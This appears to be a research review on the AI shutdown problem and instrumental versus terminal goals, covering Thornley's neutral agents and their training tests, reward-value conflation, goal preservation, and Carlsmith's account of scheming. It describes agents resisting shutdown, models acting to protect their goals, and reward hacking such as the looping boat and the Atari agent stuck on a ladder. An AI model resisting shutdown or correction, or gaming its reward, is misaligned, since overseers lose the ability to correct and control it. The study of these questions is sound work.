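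Incomplete preferences are useful because indifference to shutdown is fragile when preferences are complete. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one. Even a slight improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and the same improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

One worry is that others could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by offering it a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

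### Ignoring the odds of shutdown

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown wouldn't be safe. Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world won't face such a simple choice. It will never be certain when shutdown will come, so each of its options gives some probability to every possible length of time before shutdown. The agent can have preferences between these options because they are all gambles over the same set of lengths.

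The next assumption is that an agent with no preference between several things won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. If an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours on it, you wouldn't bribe the assistant to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between different lengths won't give anything up to shift probability from one to another. Thornley calls this *neutrality*.

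In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can resist shutdown at the cost of one paperclip.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that it runs for two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at each possible run length, and the neutral agent gives no weight to the longer expected run it would get by resisting.

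Often, neither option is better at every length. Thornley proves a stronger theorem for these cases. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of option X if shutdown comes after l steps. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

where each sum covers all the lengths that have a positive probability. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option in question. Here those probabilities are missing, so the agent behaves as if nothing it did could affect when shutdown comes. It can still know perfectly well that its actions do affect this.

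The theorem assumes that the agent obeys the usual axioms of expected utility when it compares gambles of the same length, and that its preferences across lengths are transitive. It also assumes that mixing the same third gamble into two options doesn't affect whether the agent is indifferent between them. Finally, training must fix how much a gain at one length counts against a gain at another. To prove the theorem, Thornley starts with a slightly worse version of X. He moves small amounts of utility between lengths, keeping the agent indifferent, until the result is better than Y at some length and no worse at any other. Neutrality then implies that the agent prefers this modified gamble to Y.

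A neutral agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Earning now gives $1 whether or not the agent reaches the next step, for a sum of $2 across the two cases. Investing gives nothing if the agent stops early and $3 if it continues, for a sum of $3, so the agent invests. It can therefore give up money now for more later without treating its own survival as a means of getting more, so one of the steps in the argument for instrumental convergence fails for this agent.

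### What neutrality costs

The same indifference can make the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that earns money for its user can either work for $1 or steal $2 at the first step. If it is still running at the second step, it earns another $100. Its chance of reaching the second step is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals.

Stealing gives an extra $1 at both lengths, so the neutral agent steals. The user can then expect about $3 instead of $100. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which they couldn't do with an agent that resisted shutdown. Only a shutdown signal counts as shutdown, so a neutral robot still has reason to avoid other dangers, for example by waiting for a gap in the traffic before it crosses the road.

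Neutrality doesn't always rule out resistance. Suppose surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make ten paperclips at the second step. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips at the shorter length and 10 at the longer, while allowing shutdown gives 1 and 3, so the agent may resist. Thornley expects it to put so little effort into resisting that it would almost certainly fail, because success with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

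An agent may also build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if a later event turns out to be profitable. Profitable cases then make up a larger share of those in which the agent runs for longer, which raises its expected utility conditional on running that long. Thornley notes that the agent must commit before it knows whether the event will be profitable, and that it would not build the robot if it had to give up too much to do so.

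Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons badly. The tax-dodger reasons that he would be better off keeping his money whether or not he goes to jail, so he doesn't pay. He forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley anticipated this kind of comparison. The tax-dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so by its own standards it loses nothing. That answers the charge of irrationality, but the user in the stealing example is still about $97 worse off. Thorstad adds that such losses have no upper limit, since a longer run could offer rewards of any size.

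Thorstad would rather have an agent that cares whether someone has asked it to stop. His dog wants to eat something disgusting in the street, but would rather drop it once told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running if nobody objects and to shut down if someone asks. It would care whether it had obeyed or ignored the request, even if everything afterwards was the same. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous.

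This is close to what Byrnes wants, and it has the same difficulty. Whether an agent is resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. An agent is resisting if it manipulates its user into keeping it in use, but not if it stays in use by pleasing them. Thornley thinks developers should try to teach agents this difference, and offers neutrality as a further safeguard in case they fail.

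### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the idea on simple agents that move around a small grid and collect coins. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, but the agent can press a button that extends it to eight. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

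Training consists of a series of runs in the same grid. The agent can't remember earlier runs, but the reward depends on them. In run number i, a coin of value c gives a reward of

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. They set λ to 0.9. Suppose the first two runs were both long. In the third, collecting everything available gives a reward of 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent does best by varying the length, and since it can't remember what it did before, it has to choose at random.

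Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They measured *neutrality* as the entropy of an agent's choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each length half the time. They measured *usefulness* as the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Reward used in training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
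|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| New | 0.995 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 means choosing the same length about 97% of the time, and the ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. The agents with the new reward learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary ones, so Thornley and colleagues conclude that little is lost by making agents neutral. But their measure of usefulness doesn't count the coins an agent misses by choosing a short run, which is the loss Thorstad objects to. In this grid, a perfectly neutral and useful agent would collect 2.5 coins on average, while one that always chose the long run would collect 3.

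Designers may not know m for a complicated task, so Thornley and colleagues also left it out of the formula and varied the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. At 0.5, the agent still chooses the less common length about 11% of the time.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. With two standard training methods, the agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. Their usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random made the agents less likely to overfit to the training grids. They also trained a language model on written descriptions of similar choices, and it scored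 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

These tests measure whether agents choose at random between lengths, but the argument for safety depends on whether they will pay to influence the timing of shutdown. A summary of the research, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports testing this on two language models in situations unlike those in training. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards. An agent that is neutral in Thornley's sense would never pay, so the models had learned to choose at random between lengths but had not fully learned the behaviour that is supposed to follow.

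## Do learned systems keep means and ends apart?

An agent that learns its values may come to value a means for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues use a model with only three states to show how much harm this can do.

The agent spends most of its time in a *common* state. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching a *halfway* state. From there it can move on to the *goal*, and from the goal it always returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common or halfway state indefinitely. The agent's owner gets 0 for each step in the common state, −1 for each step in the halfway state and a large reward M for each visit to the goal, and wants the highest long-run average reward.

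Suppose ε is 0.01, M is 100, and the designer makes one mistake by giving the halfway state a reward of +1 instead of −1.

| What the agent does | True average reward | Average under the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps moving | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stays halfway | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the faulty reward stays halfway forever, which is the worst it could do for its owner. If it kept moving, it would reach the goal only once every 102 steps on average, so even a reward of 100 for getting there would average less than 1 per step, which is less than the small reward it can collect at every step by staying.

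The problem is worse for agents that give more weight to future rewards. Suppose the faulty reward for the halfway state is 10. An agent in that state with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 values staying there at 100 and moving on at 107, so it moves on. With γ = 0.99, it values staying at 1,000 and moving on at 213, so it stays.

Marklund and colleagues say that a faulty reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its scale and zero point, it is a mixture of the two:

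r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV.

Here r is the true reward, β is the degree of conflation, and V is the total by which the agent's rewards from a given state onward exceed or fall short of the long-run average. If we set V to 0 in the common state, it is 97.1 halfway and 99.0 at the goal. The halfway state is worth nearly as much as the goal because the goal is only one step away, so a β just over 2% is enough to trap the agent. When M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a β of 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst possible result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

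They identify two features of the environment that make this likely. Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have a high value and are easy to revisit, but give a reward well below average.

### How the error gets into the reward

Designers sometimes reward the steps towards a goal because an agent learns faster from frequent rewards. In a boat-racing game, an agent that got points for hitting targets along the course drove in circles, hitting the same targets, and never finished a lap. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, learned to ride around the destination instead.

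In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues found a safe way to give such rewards, as Marklund and colleagues note. The designer rewards the agent for progress and deducts the same amount when it loses that progress. In the three-state example, the agent could receive 10 for entering the halfway state and lose 10 for leaving it. These amounts cancel out over a full loop, and the agent gains nothing extra by staying put.

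Designers who can't write down a reward function often try to learn one from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The standard method assumes that people tend to pick the clip with more reward in it. But people also look ahead, so they may pick a clip because of where it ends.

If each clip shows a single step from the same starting state, both contain the same reward for that state, so a person who looks ahead chooses between them by the value of the next state. The standard method records this value as a reward. With enough data, and comparisons that link all the states, it learns V, up to a constant. In the example, the agent would receive 97.1 for every step it stayed halfway, compared with an average of 1.9 if it kept moving. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, which can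 still trap the agent.

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Under the standard assumption, a person watching two clips that both stop short of the treasure has no reason to prefer either. A real person would choose the one in which the robot gets closer. Van Roy describes a remedy that scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and learns rewards and values as two separate functions. Pairs of clips that take different routes to the same state should help separate the two, because the value of the last state is then the same for both clips. But Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult and that even slight mixing can cause severe problems.

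Learned systems have confused means with ends in practice. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward assigned the rung some of the value of what came next. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

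Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Treatment often starts by asking the patient to resist washing for a minute, then builds up to longer periods. If the AI learned its reward from therapists' choices, it might value these one-minute successes as ends in themselves. A cured patient would stop coming, so the AI could get more reward by repeating the first exercise forever. A developer who noticed this would correct it, but might have to correct the next such case separately.

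In their last example, the person's terminal goal is for the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown then have instrumental value, and an agent rewarded for each step might keep taking steps without ever finishing. This differs from the usual worry that an agent will resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real reward functions. The Atari agent shows that a looser version of the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

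### When a stored value outlives its purpose

An agent can make a similar mistake even if its reward function is correct. Many learning systems store an estimate of each state's value and adjust it after each visit:

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × (reward + γV(next state) − old V(s)),

where α is the learning rate. In the chocolate example, take γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The agent has learned that being at the shop is worth 2, and then the shop stops selling chocolate. A planner that knew this would stay at home and eat the stale bar, which is worth 1. The learner makes six more trips. Its estimate for the shop has then fallen to 1.06, and 0.9 × 1.06 is less than 1, so it stays at home. The estimate remains at 1.06, although the true value is 0, because the agent never goes back to check.

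During those six trips, the agent behaves like one that enjoys visiting shops. Experience eventually changes its behaviour, whereas an agent with a built-in reward for visiting shops would keep visiting them. If learning stops before the shop runs out of chocolate, nothing corrects the estimate. The stored value no longer satisfies the Bellman equation, and the agent keeps driving to the shop as if the trip were an end in itself.

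Natural selection may have produced many human wants in a related way. Marklund and colleagues cite work on evolved reward functions, which often reward means as well as ends because this speeds up learning. Biologists use the same idea to explain why animals seem to want food and play for their own sake, although both relate to reproduction only indirectly.

### Is the distinction only a matter of degree?

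Because of cases like these, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the whole distinction is confused. He compares values to genes. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll, are so important to a plant that they hardly change, while other genes evolve in ways that help pass these stable genes on. Calling the chlorophyll genes "terminal" and the others "instrumental" would yield some correct predictions, but the chlorophyll genes are special only because they came first and so much else now depends on them.

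Ngo thinks human values grow in the same way. We start with a few early values and develop strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become values themselves, and we develop new strategies to satisfy those. We can describe the result by saying which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

Several readers replied that some wants are plainly terminal. People like the taste of chocolate whatever they believe about it, even if they have an instrumental reason not to eat it. By contrast, someone who eats spinach only for their health would stop if they learned it was bad for them.

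Other readers doubted that means usually become ends. Many people never grow to love their jobs, and people often love an activity the first time they try it. One reader compared goals to the staff of an organisation: a small research charity that grows into a large corporation may acquire new aims, such as profit and good publicity, from the people it hires. If its founders could prevent this without giving anything up, they presumably would. Ngo answered a similar objection by saying that people can't create new goals without making them terminal to some extent, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. But we can often plan directly from a goal without acquiring any new ends.

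The spinach test suggests that both sides are partly right. We can ask how much of a want would remain if the person stopped believing it led to anything else. The spinach-eater's want would disappear, while the chocolate-lover's would remain in full. Someone who took up running for their health and now enjoys it would keep part of the want. The distinction is therefore real, but a single want can be partly terminal and partly instrumental, and the proportions can change.

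Ngo also objects to the picture of the future that the distinction encourages, in which an agent first gathers resources and later spends them on what it values. The patient investor that never spends its returns is an extreme case. If an agent's means become ends as it grows, it starts to get what it values long before the spending phase begins.

### Does an agent have to keep its goals?

If agents can acquire new ends, they might also lose old ones. Lists of convergent instrumental goals often include keeping one's present goals, because an agent that stops wanting something will usually stop working towards it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, accept that keeping a goal normally helps an agent achieve it, but argue that an agent that drops its goal does not violate *means-rationality*, the requirement to take suitable means to one's ends.

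One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

Critics reply that she made her mistake on Monday. One critic gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She knows that the wall won't get painted if she doesn't press the button. She still has the goal when she chooses, and keeping it is a necessary means to achieving it.

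Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something you will need to achieve your goal. They make an exception when you give up the goal itself, because you will no longer have the goal when you fail to achieve it. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in failing to take the necessary means, whether or not you still have the goal when you fail.

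Other critics frame the disagreement as one about how an agent scores the future. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day for 100 days. On the first day, it can change its goal to baking cakes, starting the next morning.

| What the agent counts | Keeps its goal | Switches to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips over all 100 days | 1,000 | 10 |
| Paperclips made today | 10 | 10 |

An agent that counts results on all 100 days keeps its goal, while one that counts only today's results doesn't mind switching. A third kind of agent would score each day by the goal it had on that day, so it would have reason to switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve, such as the sky being above the ground.

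Southan says that the argument doesn't assume any of these rules. It concerns only what rationality forbids and doesn't predict what agents will do. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function over whole courses of events judges dropping its goal by the consequences, as it would any other action. It will usually rate dropping the goal badly, but not always. It loses nothing by dropping a goal that wouldn't have affected its later choices, and it may gain if people would otherwise switch it off for having that goal.

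The paper is more successful against the claim that every rational agent, however alien, must protect its goals. That claim needs the further premise that the agent judges the future by its present values. One critic accepted this and restated the worry, arguing that AIs will plausibly have preferences of that kind because people mostly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible but noted that it relies on assumptions about future AIs, which the original thesis was meant to avoid.

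### Do language models value things as means?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for instrumental values in language models. They described two outcomes at a time to a model, asked which it preferred, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

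To test for instrumental value, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible results. Suppose that hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time and coasting leads to it 20% of the time. If a model gives promotion a utility of 1 and no promotion a utility of 0, and it values hard work only as a means to promotion, it should give hard work 0.7 and coasting 0.2. For each scenario, they measured how far a model's utilities were from the closest set that fits this pattern. The gap shrank substantially as models became more capable. It was much larger when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

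We would expect these results if models value hard work because it leads to promotion. But a model might instead have learned from human writing that both are good, and value each for itself. Its utilities could fit the formula nearly as well, because people's praise for hard work already reflects the results it tends to bring. Alice's choice of vegetables is ambiguous in the same way.

An experimenter could apply the spinach test here too, by convincing a model that hard work reduces the chance of promotion at a particular firm and checking whether its preference for hard work disappears. The comparison with unrealistic probabilities doesn't settle the question. If the models were told those probabilities, the larger gap suggests that their preferences didn't adjust to them. If the probabilities changed only in the researchers' formula, the comparison shows that the models' utilities match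 how the world usually works, but doesn't explain why they match.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how much models value later rewards, by offering them a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different sum up to 60 months later. The larger models' answers fitted a *hyperbolic* discount curve better than an exponential one. A hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and then flattens out. For example, if both curves put the value of a reward 12 months away at 62.5% of an immediate one, the hyperbolic curve can still put it at 25% at 60 months, while the exponential curve puts it at 9.5%.

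Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future. But almost everyone who wants money wants it as a means to something else. Even a perfectly patient investor would prefer $1,000 now to $1,000 in five years, because the money could earn interest in the meantime. A preference for early money is therefore little evidence of how much an agent discounts the things it wants for their own sake.

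Larger models also preferred to avoid outcomes that would reverse their own preferences, especially their strongest ones. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not indicate that the models actively resist such changes. Other research in 2025 found that some models do act to protect their goals, apparently for terminal as well as instrumental reasons.

The evidence on power is mixed. Models of all sizes moderately preferred outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion. More capable models were generally more opposed to coercive power, although a few still favoured it. If these models valued power only as a means to other things, we would expect them to favour both kinds, unless they also opposed coercion for its own sake.

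### Do these preferences motivate the models?

A stable ranking of outcomes need not influence what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. It first confirmed that each model had consistent preferences within four subjects, including countries and government policies. Utilities fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

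Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome was one the model had ranked among the highest, and in the other, one it had ranked among the lowest. A panel of AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the prompts. They also tested other changes to the prompt.

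| Entry compared | With | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| For an outcome the model liked | For an outcome it disliked | 51.2% |
| With a strong appeal for effort | Without the appeal | 76.8% |
| By a "world-class" writer | By a "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| For a harmful cause | For no stated cause | 40.5% |

A score of 50% means that the change made no difference. The chance of getting an outcome they had ranked highly didn't reliably improve the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort reliably improved it in 25 of them. The models could therefore have done better work than they did for the outcomes they preferred.

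The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed, but they did respond to harmful causes, so they weren't ignoring the prize altogether. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and the response may come from that training rather than from any calculation about consequences. It is also possible that a model cares about an outcome but has learned to give every user the same quality of work. The experiment shows that we can't infer a model's motives from its answers to questions about what it prefers, but not that the models have no terminal values.

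Later work has also questioned how consistent the preferences are. Yamin and colleagues, cited in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), compared models' stated preferences with those revealed by their choices and found only moderate coherence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes being coherent about the content of a choice from being unaffected by details that should make no difference, and a model can do well on the first but badly on the second.

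### Does skill at long tasks require wanting something?

Soares argues that we should expect AIs to have more wants as they get better at long tasks. He defines wanting by behaviour, so an agent wants an outcome if it keeps finding ways to bring it about despite obstacles. For example, we might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

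The world is too complicated for an agent to plan every step of a long project in advance, and an agent that changed goals at each unexpected obstacle would rarely finish. Soares therefore thinks that anything that reliably completes long projects must be good at returning to its target. He adds that this target might differ from the one its developers trained it to pursue. Early humans behaved as though they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, but they actually wanted things like good food and company, and their descendants invented birth control.

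One critic objects that a system can be very good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. We could test this by asking the same system about Y and seeing whether it still tries to bring about X. If it doesn't, it can pursue targets but isn't attached to any one of them. Language-model agents already return to an assigned target after a setback, but this kind of wanting wouldn't make an AI resist the people who assigned the target.

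A defender of Soares replied that a system that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something, even if this kind of wanting is much safer. Both sides agree that competent agents keep returning to their targets, but they disagree about whether an agent will pursue the same target in every task. Success at long tasks isn't enough to show which side is right.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some indirect evidence. It compares models' scores on simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability with their results on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench results, and scores on three other tests correlated above 0.8. These preliminary results fit the idea that long tasks require an agent to cope with obstacles, but they don't show whether the agent would pursue anything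 once the task was over.

When Soares made this argument, AI systems were poor at long tasks. As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Performance on tasks this long is hard to measure precisely because few tests include many of them. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more.

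In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains how a model could work on a long project without caring about the distant future. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for the next step each time something changes. The AI cares only about the reward you give it for each suggestion. If you can recognise a good suggestion, the AI's best way to get its reward is to give you good suggestions, and following them could make you the money. The AI would then have helped with a project lasting more than a year without caring about anything beyond your next response.

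This depends on the person's judgement. If the AI can persuade them to reward bad advice, they will get plans that look good but don't work. Carlsmith also concedes that some projects may be too hard for people to check, and that someone could fairly easily turn such an AI into one that pursues long-term goals.

### How training might create longer-term concerns

Even if developers want a model that cares only about the short term, training may produce one that cares about longer periods. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the developers choose to reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training pushes the model to care about consequences. Training that runs from January to the end of June can't directly punish a model for ignoring what happens in August, but the incentivised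 episode could be up to six months long, even if the developers think of each day as a separate episode.

Suppose each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to care only about the current day, it will learn to take the 1. David Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents in situations like this in 2020. Agents trained with policy gradients, a basic method, learned to take the reward. Some agents trained with Q-learning learned to give the reward away almost 90% of the time, even though the method was set to ignore rewards on later days.

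Q-learning stores an average of the rewards that have followed each action. An agent that usually gives tends to receive 10 from its gift the day before, so its average for giving rises even though today's gift did not cause that reward. A developer who knew only that each episode lasted a day would have wrongly expected the agent not to give.

Carlsmith argues that a model can also come to care about what happens after the incentivised episode. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward in training, and the learning process might settle on the second, perhaps because it is simpler. Evolution is a loose precedent, since it has been running for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about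 what happens a trillion years from now.

Developers may also deliberately train for long-term goals. A company might reward a model today for decisions that look likely to increase the company's profits over several years. The model could learn to please whoever assesses its decisions. But if the assessors are good enough, the best way to earn the reward may be to care about long-term profit itself.

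Some ordinary safety training has a similar aim. A company training a model to be harmless may reward the model one conversation at a time, but it wants the model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.
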